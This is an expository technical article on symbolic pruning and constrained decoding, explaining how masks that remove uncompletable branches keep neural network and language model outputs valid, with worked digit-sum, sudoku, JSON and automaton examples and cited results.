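# Symbolic pruning of impossible branches when sampling from a neural network

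## Building a structured answer one choice at a time

Symbolic pruning keeps a neural network's output within fixed rules. Many networks build an answer one part at a time. A language model writes text token by token (a token is a unit of text, often part of a word), and other networks lay out a route move by move or fill a sudoku grid cell by cell. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next part. A pruner is a separate program, usually plain logic or arithmetic, that checks these options against the rules. It gives zero probability to every option that cannot lead to a valid answer and rescales the rest to sum to one before the next part is sampled.

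The technique matters most where violating a single constraint makes the whole answer unusable. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) gives the example of a clinical system that recommends combinations of medicines. However accurate the system is on average, it must never recommend a pair with a known contraindication.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of such a network produces one number for each option, called a score or logit. Scores can be negative, and they have no fixed sum. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

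$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a network reads an image of a handwritten digit and gives the digits 5, 3 and 6 scores of 1.8, 1.1 and 0, and each of the other seven digits a score of −10. The exponentials of the three highest scores are 6.05, 3.00 and 1.00, so softmax gives those digits probabilities of about 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The other seven digits share about 0.003 percent of the probability. Softmax alone can make an option as unlikely as one wants, but it can never exclude it, because $e$ to any finite power is positive.

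Language models apply the same formula to their whole vocabulary of tokens (*Attention Meets Reachability*, 2026), and game-playing agents apply it to their possible actions.

An answer with several parts needs one more piece of mathematics. Write the answer as $w = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of the separate choices, each one conditional on the choices before it:

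$$p(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

This is the autoregressive factorisation. It holds exactly for any distribution and can greatly reduce the number of outputs a network needs. In *A-NESI*, Van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022) work out the saving for a network that predicts the sum of two $N$-digit numbers. There are $2 \cdot 10^N - 1$ possible sums, so a network with one output per sum would need about two quadrillion outputs for 15-digit numbers. A network that predicts the sum digit by digit needs $10N + 2$ outputs, or 152 for 15-digit numbers.

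The formula conditions each choice on the earlier ones because choices made independently can combine into wrong answers. Suppose a model should answer (5, 8) half the time and (8, 5) the other half. If it chooses the two digits independently, with even odds at each position, half its answers will be (5, 5) or (8, 8).

### Sampling as a walk down a tree

To sample an answer, a program draws $w_1$ from the network's first distribution, feeds that choice back into the network, draws $w_2$ from the second distribution, and so on until the answer is complete. The possible runs form a tree. The root is the empty answer, each branch is one choice, and each leaf is a complete answer. The points in between are partial answers, which consist of the choices made so far. When the choices come in a fixed order, a partial answer is also called a prefix. One sample is one walk from the root to a leaf,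 and the probability of reaching a given leaf is the product of the probabilities of the choices along the way. The walk takes as many steps as the answer has parts, however many leaves the tree has.

Van Krieken and colleagues draw this tree for the formula "A or B", where A and B can each be true or false. Of the four leaves, only the one where both are false violates the formula. B can therefore take either value if A comes out true, but if A comes out false, only the branch where B is true is left.

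Digits in a number have an obvious order, left to right, but a sudoku has no obvious order and could be filled by rows, columns or blocks. One could drop the order and describe a partial answer as a set of filled cells, but then different sequences of choices can lead to the same partial answer, so the partial answers no longer form a tree. A fixed order is simpler, and most systems in this literature use one.

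At any point in the tree, the network gives probabilities only for the next branch, not the probability that the walk, if continued without constraints, will end at a valid leaf. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) identifies this as a basic computational obstacle, because the factorisation makes each next step easy to compute but provides no efficient general way to condition on a rule about the whole answer.

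### Two digits that sum to 13

A small task from neurosymbolic research, which combines neural networks with explicit symbolic rules, illustrates this. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *DeepProbLog* to test a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic. Each training example consists of two images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, labelled only with the sum of the two digits. The logic program contains the rule of addition, and the network has to learn to recognise individual digits from the sums.

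Say the images show a 5 and an 8, so their sum is 13, and the task is to find the two digits. Of the 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of digits, six are valid because they add up to 13: (4, 9), (5, 8), (6, 7), (7, 6), (8, 5) and (9, 4).

In this example, the network gives the first image the probabilities from above: 0.60 for 5, 0.30 for 3 and 0.10 for 6. It gives the second image 0.80 for 8, 0.10 for 7 and 0.10 for 3, whatever the first digit was. (The remaining digits have negligible probability.) One valid path goes through 5 and then 8, and a free walk takes it with probability 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. If the first digit is 3, the second would have to be 10, so all ten leaves under that branch are invalid. A free walk takes this branch with probability 0.30, and it is then certain to fail, although the sum comes out wrong only at the second choice.

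A valid answer can still be incorrect. The pair (4, 9) also sums to 13, but it is the wrong reading of these two images. Van Krieken and colleagues distinguish validity from correctness, and this distinction limits what one can conclude from a guarantee of validity.

Researchers still use the task because they can easily make it harder. Two two-digit numbers can sum to 135 in 64 ways, and each further digit multiplies the number of possibilities by about ten. Van Krieken and colleagues added pairs of numbers with up to 15 digits each. In November 2026, Konathala and colleagues used arithmetic tasks with up to 1,024 digits.

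A constraint is a function $c$ that takes a complete answer and returns 1 if the answer is valid and 0 if it is not. Here $c(w_1, w_2) = 1$ exactly when $w_1 + w_2 = 13$. Constraints can also express more complex rules. In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) use them to require that exactly one label is true, that a set of preferences forms a complete ranking, or that chosen edges in a graph form a path. Because $c$ is defined only for complete answers, it has no value when only $w_1 = 3$ has been chosen. A pruner therefore needs another procedure to decide whether any valid answer can still be reached.

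### Penalise, retry or prune

One response to invalid answers is to train the network out of them. Xu and colleagues add a term called the semantic loss to the quantity that training minimises. It is, up to a constant factor, the negative logarithm of the total probability that the network puts on valid answers:

$$L = -\log \sum_{w \,:\, c(w) = 1} p(w)$$

In the digit example, the only valid answers with noticeable probability are (5, 8), at 0.48, and (6, 7), at 0.01. Their total is 0.49, which gives a loss of 0.71 using the natural logarithm. If training raises the total to 0.99, the loss falls to 0.01, but one unconstrained sample in a hundred still breaks the rule. The loss reaches zero only when invalid answers have no probability, which softmax does not allow with finite scores.

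In practice the remainder can be much larger. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*, trained a network to find shortest paths in a 4-by-4 grid with a third of its edges removed. Without the semantic loss, the network got 85.9 percent of the individual edges right, but only 7.0 percent of its outputs were valid paths. With the loss, 69.9 percent were valid. Adding a term that pushes the network towards confidence in valid answers raised this to 91.6 percent. These are large gains for a change to training alone, but they still leave 30.1 percent of outputs invalid with the semantic loss and 8.4 percent with the extra term.

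Raising the weight of the semantic loss in training may not close the gap. Ahmed and colleagues tried a heavy weight on a generator of Super Mario Bros. levels, where the tiles of a pipe have to fit together. The generator could satisfy this rule by making levels without pipes, so they had to introduce the penalty late in training and increase it gradually. Upreti and Belle (2026), in *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary*, call such a constraint soft, because training can trade it off against everything else in the loss. A hard constraint is one that no output can break.

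The benefit also depends on the task. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes the constraint. When the constraint was correct, the semantic loss changed the average F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) by at most 0.02, but it raised the score on sudoku by 0.11 to 0.15.

Another response leaves the network as it is and checks its work. Rejection sampling draws a complete answer, evaluates $c$, throws the answer away if the result is 0, and starts again from the root. Let $Z$ be the probability that a free walk ends in a valid answer. The average number of attempts is then $1/Z$, which is about two for the network above. A valid answer $w$ can come out on the first attempt, or on the second after one failure, and so on, so its overall probability is

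$$p(w)\left[1 + (1-Z) + (1-Z)^2 + \dots\right] = \frac{p(w)}{Z}$$

Rejection sampling raises the probability of every valid answer by the same factor. The network made (5, 8) 48 times as likely as (6, 7), and that ratio stays the same among the accepted answers. The method also requires only the constraint, not an analysis of partial answers.

It is slow when $Z$ is small. If every pair of digits were equally likely, $Z$ would be 0.06 and a valid sample would take about 17 attempts on average, which is tolerable. But van Krieken and colleagues count about $10^{21}$ valid sudoku grids among $9^{81}$ ways of filling the cells, so a grid filled at random is valid roughly once in $10^{56}$ attempts. A trained network does far better than random filling, but an untrained one does not, and many systems need samples during training. For this reason, van Krieken and colleagues propose using a pruner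 to draw training samples for tightly constrained problems.

Pruning happens during the walk. At the root of the digit tree, the pruner forbids 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the probabilities of the remaining digits are scaled up to sum to 1. If the walk then takes 5, the pruner forbids every second digit except 8. The first complete answer is therefore valid, so no retry is needed. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) distinguishes pruning from training by its effect on the support, the set of outputs with nonzero probability. Prompting and fine-tuning change the probabilities inside the support, while pruning removes options from it.

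This method also has drawbacks. The program needs access to the network's probabilities at every step, whereas rejection sampling needs only finished answers. Somebody has to write a procedure that judges partial answers. The step-by-step rescaling can also change the odds between valid answers, which in this example drop from 48:1 to 6:1.

CASPER enforces hard constraints in another way. It moves the network's probabilities to a nearby point where the top option is allowed. Konathala and colleagues, who developed the system, prove that it always selects the allowed option with the highest original probability. Given the same probabilities and allowed options, a pruner that takes the most probable remaining option instead of sampling would make the same choice.

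### One operation, several names

The term "symbolic pruner" comes from A-NeSI, a system that van Krieken and colleagues published in December 2022. They presented the pruner as new and said it guarantees that the system's output satisfies its constraints. The pruner is optional, which may be why Konathala and colleagues, in a comparison of seven methods, mark A-NeSI as giving no such guarantee.

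In work on language models, pruning impossible branches is called constrained decoding, which *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) traces to a 2006 paper by Tromble and Eisner. In the 2023 system, a parser uses a grammar to find which tokens may follow the text so far, and the program removes all others from the model's distribution. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) applies the idea to retrieval, where the model must produce the identifier of an item in a catalogue. The permitted identifiers form a prefix tree, and the program cuts any path that leaves it.

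In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, this technique is called action masking. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found it in game-playing systems from 2017 onwards, usually with only a few sentences of explanation. In their example, four actions have equal scores, so softmax gives each a probability of 0.25. If the rules forbid the third action, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying softmax. The third probability becomes effectively zero and the other three become 0.33. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) uses the same method to assign jobs to machines. In *DeepProofLog* (2025), one version of the system treats the digit-sum task as reinforcement learning and uses a logic program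 to mask invalid actions.

The arithmetic on the probabilities is the same in all three fields, but the test that decides which choices to exclude can differ. Huang and Ontañón's masks exclude actions that the rules of the game forbid in the current state, such as walking into a wall. In the digit task, a first digit of 3 breaks no rule when the program chooses it, so the pruner has to look ahead to exclude it.

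## When a partial answer can still be completed

Looking ahead means checking whether a partial answer is completable, meaning that at least one sequence of further choices would make it a valid answer. For an answer with $n$ parts, the first $i$ choices, $w_{1:i}$, are completable if there are values $w_{i+1}, \dots, w_n$ for which $c(w_1, \dots, w_n) = 1$. A complete answer has no choices left to make, so it is completable exactly when it is valid.

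The pruner applies this test to every option $j$ for the next choice:

$$s(j \mid w_{1:i-1}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, j) \text{ is completable} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The list of these ones and zeros at one step is the mask. With the mask, pruning and rescaling become a single formula:

$$q(j \mid w_{1:i-1}) = \frac{p(j \mid w_{1:i-1}) \, s(j \mid w_{1:i-1})}{\sum_{k} p(k \mid w_{1:i-1}) \, s(k \mid w_{1:i-1})}$$

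The formula comes from van Krieken and colleagues, who allow $s$ to be any function that returns 0 or 1, so the formula also covers pruners that sometimes get the test wrong. A pruner is exact if it agrees with the definition of $s$ above at every step.

Whether a partial answer can be completed depends only on which answers are valid, so each constraint has a single exact pruner, however its rules are written. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves this for grammars. If two grammars generate the same set of texts, they produce the same mask after every prefix, though computing it may take much longer with one grammar than with the other.

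For text, the definition needs two additions. A token can stand for several characters, so the prefix has to be completable after all of them. If a text has one open bracket, the pruner must reject a token that closes two, even if it would allow a token that closes one. Texts also vary in length, so the model needs a way to stop, usually a special end marker. The pruner allows this marker only if the text so far is valid.

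### The digit task, step by step

Van Krieken and colleagues illustrate their pruner on images of a 5 and an 8. In this version of the task, A-NeSI is not given the sum. It samples the two digits of the sum first, then the digit in the first image and the digit in the second, so an answer has four parts. The answer is valid if the two image digits add up to the sum.

The first digit of the sum can be 0 or 1, and either can lead to a complete answer. If the walk takes 1, the pruner rules out only 9 as the second digit, because the sum would then be 19 and two digits add up to 18 at most.

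Suppose the walk takes 3, which makes the sum 13. The pruner then works as in the earlier example. It forbids 0 to 3 for the first image and, if 5 is chosen there, allows only 8 for the second. Rescaling gives 8 a probability of 1, even if the network had given it one in a thousand, so the network's reading of the second image has no effect at this last step.

### Why an exact pruner works

With an exact pruner, every walk ends in a valid answer, and every valid answer that the network could produce before pruning remains possible. The proof assumes that answers have a fixed number of parts, at least one valid answer exists, and the network gives every option a positive probability, as softmax does with finite scores.

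Induction over the steps of the walk shows that it always ends in a valid answer. At the root, the empty answer is completable because a valid answer exists. Suppose the walk has reached a completable prefix with $i-1$ choices. By definition, at least one valid answer begins with this prefix. The next choice in that answer leads to another completable prefix, so the pruner allows it. The mask therefore contains at least one 1, the sum in the denominator is positive, and the program can draw a next choice. Whichever allowed option it draws, the new prefix is again completable. After $n$ steps, the answer is completable and has nothing left to add, so it is valid.

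To see that no valid answer disappears, take any valid $w$. Each of its prefixes is completable, because $w$ itself is a valid completion. The pruner therefore allows every choice on the path to $w$. Let $Z_i$ be the total probability of the allowed options at step $i$ of this path, before rescaling. The probability of $w$ after pruning is

$$q(w) = \frac{p(w)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n}$$

No $Z_i$ is greater than 1, so pruning never makes a valid answer less likely than in a free walk. In the earlier example with a given sum of 13, the allowed first digits had a total probability of 0.70. After a 5, the only allowed second digit had a probability of 0.80. The probability of (5, 8) therefore rises from 0.48 to 0.48 / (0.70 × 0.80), or about 0.86. The probability of (6, 7) rises by a much larger factor, from 0.01 to about 0.14, so the odds between the two answers change.

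The assumption of positive probabilities can fail in practice because some programs discard all but the most likely tokens before sampling. If a program does this before applying the mask, it may discard every token the pruner would have allowed. Applying the mask first avoids the problem.

The fixed-length assumption matters more. *Attention Meets Reachability* uses a similar induction for text to conclude that every text that ends with the end marker is valid. This leaves open whether the text ever ends.

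### Pruning too little and pruning too much

A pruner that is not exact can make two kinds of mistake, and they have very different symptoms.

If the pruner allows a choice that has no valid completion, the walk enters a dead end. Suppose the pruner in the digit task only checked that the sum of the digits so far does not exceed 13. It would allow a first digit of 3, and an exact mask at the next step would then consist of ten zeros. The denominator would be zero, so there would be nothing to rescale, and the program would have to go back, start again or give up. Without an exact check at the last step, it would return an invalid answer.

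It is easy to write pruning rules that look sufficient but allow dead ends. In another A-NeSI experiment, a network plans a route across a map from the video game *Warcraft*, from the top left corner to the bottom right. At each step it picks one of eight directions, and the pruner forbids moves that leave the map or return to a tile already visited. These rules do not guarantee a path, although Van Krieken and colleagues write that they ensure one, if not the shortest. A route can follow the rules along the top row to the second-to-last tile, then go down, right and up into the top right corner. It has then visited all three neighbouring tiles, so it has no allowed move left.

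Van Krieken and colleagues accept that simple local rules like these miss some impossible branches. They argue that this does not bias the network, because it will eventually learn which choices cannot lead to a valid answer. That may be enough for training, where a few wasted samples do little harm, but it does not guarantee that the network will never sample an impossible branch, because softmax gives every choice a nonzero probability.

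The opposite mistake is to forbid a choice that does have a valid completion. For example, a pruner for the sum of 13 might forbid 4 as well as 0 to 3. Every answer it produces would be valid and no walk would get stuck, but it could never produce (4, 9). The system would always misread images of a 4 followed by a 9, and checking its outputs against the constraint would never reveal why. A better test is to take known valid answers and check that the pruner allows each of their choices in turn.

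Over-pruning produces an error message only when it removes the last remaining option. If the pruner wrongly forbids 8 after a 5, the mask is all zeros, just as in a dead end, even though (5, 8) is a valid answer. You therefore can't tell from an empty mask what went wrong. The pruner may have been too lenient at an earlier step or too strict at this one, or there may never have been a valid answer, as with a request for two digits that sum to 19.

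### Unbroken rules, completability and length limits

Many descriptions of constrained decoding say that it removes tokens that would break the rules. This can refer to three different tests.

The weakest test is to check whether the partial answer has already broken a rule. This takes little compute, and for some constraints it is enough. If the only rule is that no two neighbouring letters may be the same, and there are at least two letters to choose from, any text that satisfies the rule so far can be extended without breaking it. In Sudoku, a grid can break no rule and still be impossible to complete. If a row contains the digits 1 to 8 and the column through its one empty cell contains a 9, no digit has been repeated, but nothing fits in that cell.

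A stronger test checks whether the partial answer can be completed into a valid answer of some length. This is enough for two digits or a sudoku grid, where the length is fixed. For text, a program normally stops the language model after a set number of tokens, so the strongest test checks whether a valid answer can be finished within the tokens that remain. A mask based on this test is called a budget-aware mask.

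In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) explain the difference with JSON, a common format for structured data that encloses each object in braces. Objects can contain other objects, so a model can keep opening new braces without closing the old ones. Enough closing braces would complete the text at any step, but the output is invalid if the program reaches its limit before the model writes them.

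A toy example shows how often a text can reach its token limit before it is complete. Suppose a text consists only of braces, one per token, and ends when the last open brace closes. The ordinary mask checks only whether a text can be completed at some length, so it forbids only a closing brace at the start. Suppose also that, after the first brace, the network opens another with probability 0.6 and closes one with probability 0.4 at each step. With a limit of six tokens, about 54 percent of texts finish in time. A higher limit helps a little, but a third of all texts would never finish even with no limit, because the network opens braces more often than it closes them.

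A budget-aware mask for the same limit counts the open braces. After three opening braces, three tokens remain and all of them have to be closing braces, so the mask forbids a fourth opening brace. Every text now finishes within six tokens. The tests give these results:

| Partial answer | No rule broken yet? | Completable at some length? | Completable within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit 3, sum 13 | yes | no | no |
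| `{{{{`, limit of six tokens | yes | yes, with eight tokens | no |
| `{{{`, limit of six tokens | yes | yes | yes |

Dang and colleagues define the ordinary mask as removing a token only if no valid text of any length begins with the resulting prefix. Confusingly, they describe the removed tokens as ones that "immediately violate" the constraint, which sounds like the weakest test. They call the budget-aware version globally constrained decoding. As far as they know, the widely used tools, including Outlines, XGrammar and the constrained output in OpenAI's API, all use the ordinary mask and so do not guarantee a valid text within a given limit.

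The induction works again with a length limit. Dang and colleagues pad shorter texts so that every answer has exactly $n$ tokens, and count a prefix as completable only if a valid text of that length begins with it. The budget-aware mask is the exact pruner for a stricter constraint, that the text must be both valid and within the limit. The ordinary mask prunes too little for this constraint because it allows dead ends, prefixes that can no longer be completed within the limit. The guarantee still requires that some valid text fits within the limit, since otherwise the mask is empty at the first step.

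Dang and colleagues measured how much this matters for function calling, where a language model answers a request by writing a call to another program. For example, a question about the weather in New York should produce a call to a weather function with the city filled in. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples from a public dataset, with a limit of 128 tokens per answer. The model wrote the calls either in JSON or in a shorter format resembling Python. They generated several candidate texts, called particles, in parallel, and compared the two masks with 4 particles and with 16.

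| Share of valid outputs | JSON, 4 particles | JSON, 16 particles | Python-like, 4 particles | Python-like, 16 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 95.3% | 95.4% | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| Budget-aware mask | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary mask allows only prefixes that can still be completed, so the invalid outputs should all be texts that ran out of tokens. Nearly one in twenty JSON outputs were invalid, even though most answers in this task are short. Using four times as many particles barely changed that rate. The Python-like format produced fewer invalid outputs, possibly because its calls take fewer tokens.

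The budget-aware mask added very little time. Generating a token took 1.86 milliseconds on average with it, compared with 1.83 with the ordinary mask and 1.69 with no mask. For constraints that the budget-aware method can handle, the ordinary mask is therefore hard to justify when a program has a fixed token limit and needs valid output every time. A longer limit would presumably also reduce the failures, but it would not rule them out.

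### An exact pruner for long sums

For some problems, a little algebra replaces the search for a completion. Van Krieken and colleagues derive an exact pruner for the sum of two $N$-digit numbers whose running time grows only in proportion to $N$. (They expect pruners for most other problems to be much more expensive.)

The sum is given, and it has $N+1$ digits, the first of which may be 0. The walk chooses the digits of the first number from left to right, followed by the digits of the second. After $k$ digits of the first number, let $p$ be the number that these digits form, and let $l$ be the number formed by the first $k+1$ digits of the sum. The prefix is completable exactly when

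$$0 \le l - p \le 10^k - S$$

Here $S$ is 1 if the remaining digits of the sum are all 9 or if no digits remain, and 0 otherwise.

The left-hand inequality stops the first number from exceeding the sum. The right-hand one makes sure that the two numbers can still become large enough. Suppose $m = N - k$ digits of the first number are still open. The largest possible total comes from filling them with nines and making the second number all nines as well:

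$$(p+1) \cdot 10^m - 1 + 10^N - 1 = (p + 1 + 10^k) \cdot 10^m - 2$$

The sum can always be reached if $l$ is less than $p + 10^k$, and never if $l$ is greater. If the two are equal, the remaining digits of the sum can form any number up to $10^m - 2$. The term $S$ handles the one exception, $10^m - 1$, which is a row of nines (or, when $m$ is 0, no digits at all).

In an example where two two-digit numbers sum to 135, $l$ is 13 for the first digit and the remaining digit of the sum is 5, so $S$ is 0. The condition $13 - p \le 10$ allows the digits 3 to 9. A first digit of 2 fails because the largest possible sum is then 29 + 99 = 128.

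For the second digit, $l$ is 135 and no digits remain, so $S$ is 1 and the condition becomes $135 - p \le 99$. The first number must therefore be at least 36. After a 3, the pruner allows 6, 7, 8 and 9, and after any higher first digit it allows all ten. That makes 4 + 60 = 64 possible first numbers, which matches the 64 ways of reaching 135. The first number determines the second. If the first is 62, the second must be 73, so the pruner allows only a 7 and then only a 3.

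If the sum is 139 instead, $l$ is still 13 for the first digit, but the remaining digit is 9, so $S$ is 1. The condition $13 - p \le 9$ allows only first digits from 4 to 9. This is correct because the largest total with a first digit of 3 is 39 + 99 = 138, one short of the target.

The condition printed in the A-NeSI paper is wrong for this case. It sets $S$ to 1 if all digits of the sum from position $k+1$ onwards are 9. The proof beneath it correctly starts at position $k+2$, so the error is only in how the rule is stated. In 139, position 2 holds a 3, so the printed version sets $S$ to 0 and allows a first digit of 3. At the next step the second number would have to be at least 100, so the pruner rejects all ten digits and sampling cannot continue. The same wording appears in van Krieken's dissertation, *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024).

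The slip is also easy to miss. For two-digit numbers, it affects only nine of the 199 possible sums (109, 119 and so on up to 189) and allows one wrong first digit in each. It never forbids a digit it should allow. For one-digit numbers, it has no effect, because no digits of the sum remain after the first choice and $S$ is 1 under both versions. A test on the original task with two single digits would therefore miss it. Comparing the printed rule with a brute-force search for all 199 sums and all ten first digits takes 1,990 checks and reveals all nine errors.

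## How a program decides whether a completion exists

The rule for long sums is fast because addition is simple enough to analyse beforehand. Most constraints have no such formula, so the program has to work out during sampling whether a partial answer can be completed. Van Krieken and colleagues describe four kinds of pruner: a derived formula, a general-purpose solver, a set of local rules and a trained network. A formula or a solver can be exact. Local rules and trained networks usually make some mistakes, but local rules are easy to write and a trained network runs quickly.

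### Formulas, solvers, local rules and trained checkers

A formula gives quick and exact answers, but somebody has to find and prove a new one for every constraint.

A SAT solver is far more general. It takes a logical formula about statements that can be true or false and searches for values that make the formula true. For a sudoku, one statement might be "the top left cell contains a 5". The pruner adds the choices made so far to the formula and runs the solver on the result. If the solver finds suitable values for the remaining statements, those values describe a completion. If it proves that none exist, the pruner forbids the choice.

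This works for any constraint that can be written as a formula of this kind, but it has two drawbacks. The program must first spell out each general rule case by case, a step called grounding. In a 9-by-9 sudoku, the rule that no digit repeats in a row becomes 2,916 clauses, one for each pair of cells in a row and each digit. The solver must then run for every option at every step, up to 729 times for an empty grid, and a single run can be slow in the worst case. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that years of design advances let solvers handle sizeable problems, and they find solvers particularly attractive where safety and verifiability are critical.

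Local rules depend only on the next choice and its surroundings. The *Warcraft* route planner has two, which require a route to stay on the map and never revisit a tile. These rules allow some dead ends, and they don't account for the task's goal of finding the route with the lowest total weight. Each tile has a weight between 0.8 and 9.2. From the top left corner, a route may step right and then diagonally down and left to the tile directly below the start. A single step down would reach the same tile without adding the extra tile's weight, so this route can't have the lowest total on any map. A stricter local rule could forbid moving to any tile that borders a tile visited before the current one. That would remove such detours without removing any lowest-weight route, but it would still allow many routes with high totals.

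A trained checker is a neural network that predicts whether a partial answer can be completed. Van Krieken and colleagues suggest the idea but leave it to future work. Botta, Li and colleagues trained one for a language model that writes test cases for Python functions, in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025). When their checker rejects the text so far, the program deletes the last few tokens, rewrites them using the model's most probable choices, and continues from there. It deletes several tokens because the mistake may come before the last one. The method was more accurate than ordinary rejection sampling, used less computation and produced more diverse results. However, it offers no guarantee, because a trained checker can reject a prefix that is completable or accept one that isn't. Botta and colleagues expect it to be less reliable on prefixes that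 differ from its training data.

### Following an automaton forwards and backwards

For many rules about text, a program can test completability exactly without a solver. It represents the rule as a finite automaton, a diagram of a fixed number of states connected by arrows. Each arrow is labeled with a symbol, such as a character, a token or a robot's action. A text is valid if its symbols lead from the start state to an accepting state.

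Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, use a small example in which a valid text consists of one a, any number of b's and c's, one d and any number of e's. Three states are enough for this, and a fourth can collect all texts that have gone wrong. The table lists the next state for each symbol:

| Current state | a | b | c | d | e |
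|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 (accepting) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 (gone wrong) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Forward reachability follows the text written so far. After "ab", the automaton is in state 1. From there every symbol leads to some state, so the forward pass alone doesn't exclude any symbol.

Backward reachability finds the states from which acceptance is still possible. It starts with the accepting state, 2, and repeatedly adds every state that has an arrow into the set. It adds state 1 because d leads from there to state 2, then state 0 because a leads from there to state 1. It never adds state 3, because all of that state's arrows lead back to itself. This pass does not depend on the text, so the program can run it once before generation starts.

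Together the two passes give the mask. After "ab", the pruner allows b, c and d because they lead to states 1 and 2, which can reach acceptance. It forbids a and e because they lead to state 3, which can't reach acceptance. It also forbids the end marker, because state 1 is not accepting. If the backward pass records how many steps each state needs to reach acceptance, the mask can also enforce a length limit. For example, if there is room for only one more symbol after "ab", the mask allows only d.

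Dang and colleagues store the arrows as matrices of zeros and ones. A graphics processor can then compute the mask for the whole vocabulary at once, which helps explain why their budget-aware mask added so little time.

The automaton above is deterministic, so each symbol leads from a given state to exactly one next state. In a nondeterministic automaton, a symbol can lead to several states or to none, and a text is valid if at least one of its paths ends in an accepting state. The forward pass then keeps a set of current states, and the pruner allows a symbol if it leads from any of them to a state that can still reach an accepting state. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent, but the equivalent may need a separate state for every set of original states that can occur, which is up to $2^n$ sets for $n$ original states.

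Dang and colleagues show how this happens in function calling. Their example function has optional arguments $x_1$ to $x_n$ and $y_1$ to $y_n$, and a call is valid if it includes at least one matching pair, such as $x_3$ and $y_3$. After reading the x's, a deterministic automaton must distinguish every combination of them, because each leaves different y's that would complete a pair. For 20 pairs, there are more than a million combinations. A nondeterministic automaton can check for each pair in parallel on separate paths. Dang and colleagues found that its size grew linearly with $n$, while the smallest deterministic version grew exponentially.

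They saw the same problem with a realistic constraint, a grammar for the database language SQL:

| Symbols on the arrows | Nondeterministic states | Deterministic states |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 7,999 | 57,263 |
| Tokens | 31,858 | construction ran out of memory |

The mask depends on the token version because a language model chooses tokens, and the deterministic construction failed altogether for that version. In practice, this limits tools that need a deterministic automaton, such as Ctrl-G, an earlier system for constrained decoding.

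### Parsing a text that is still growing

An automaton with a fixed number of states cannot keep track of brackets nested to any depth, so programming languages and data formats such as JSON usually rely on context-free grammars, whose rules can refer to themselves. A program that follows such a grammar needs a current state and a stack, which lists the constructs that are still open. *Attention Meets Reachability* describes a completability test in which the pruner allows a token if at least one combination of state and stack after that token can still lead to acceptance.

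Parsing the whole text again for every token would waste time, so the program keeps its earlier results and extends them. Several current systems do this with a method that Earley published in 1970, which Hua, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks*, also use. An Earley parser stores, for every position in the text, the rules that it has partly matched. It updates them with three operations called Predict, Scan and Complete. Take a small grammar with three rules:

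- `pair → ( item )`
- `item → x`
- `item → pair`

A pair must start with an opening bracket. The unfinished rule then needs an item, so Predict adds both rules for items and, through the second, the rule for a new pair. The next character can be x or another opening bracket. If the model writes x, Scan moves past it, which finishes the item. Complete then advances the unfinished pair past the item, so that the pair now needs a closing bracket. At each step, the mask contains the characters that some unfinished rule needs next.

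This test is exact only if every rule can produce a finite text. If somebody adds the rules `item → list` and `list → y list` but no rule that ends a list, the parser will allow y after y, although no finite text can complete the list. Hua and colleagues avoid such dead ends by leaving out every rule that cannot produce a finite text.

*Attention Meets Reachability* also shows how much two equivalent grammars can differ in speed. Both of its example grammars generate all texts made of a's and b's, so both produce a mask that forbids nothing. The first grammar adds one letter at a time, and the work per letter stays constant. The second joins any two shorter texts into a longer one, so a parser that tracks every possible grouping has to store $t(t-1)/2$ new groupings for the letter at position $t$, or 499,500 for the thousandth letter.

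### Tokens that do not match the grammar

Parsers for programming languages usually work in two stages. A lexer groups characters into terminals, such as names, numbers and operators, and the parser then checks the order of the terminals. A language model's tokens have different boundaries, so one token may contain half a name, or the end of one terminal and the beginning of the next.

Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, explain the difficulty with two terminals. B is an a followed by one or more b's, and C is an a followed by one or more c's. The grammar requires B and C to alternate, starting with B and ending with C. If the model's vocabulary consists of the tokens a, b, c, ab, ac and aba, the exact masks are:

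| Text so far | Allowed tokens | Forbidden tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | a, ab, aba | b, c, ac |
| ab | a, b, ac | c, ab, aba |
| aba | c | a, b, ab, ac, aba |

The token aba contains a complete B and the first letter of another terminal. That terminal must be a C, so only c can follow. A pruner that checked only finished terminals would also allow b, because the initial B would still be the only finished terminal. The result, abab, has no valid completion because its second terminal can only become another B.

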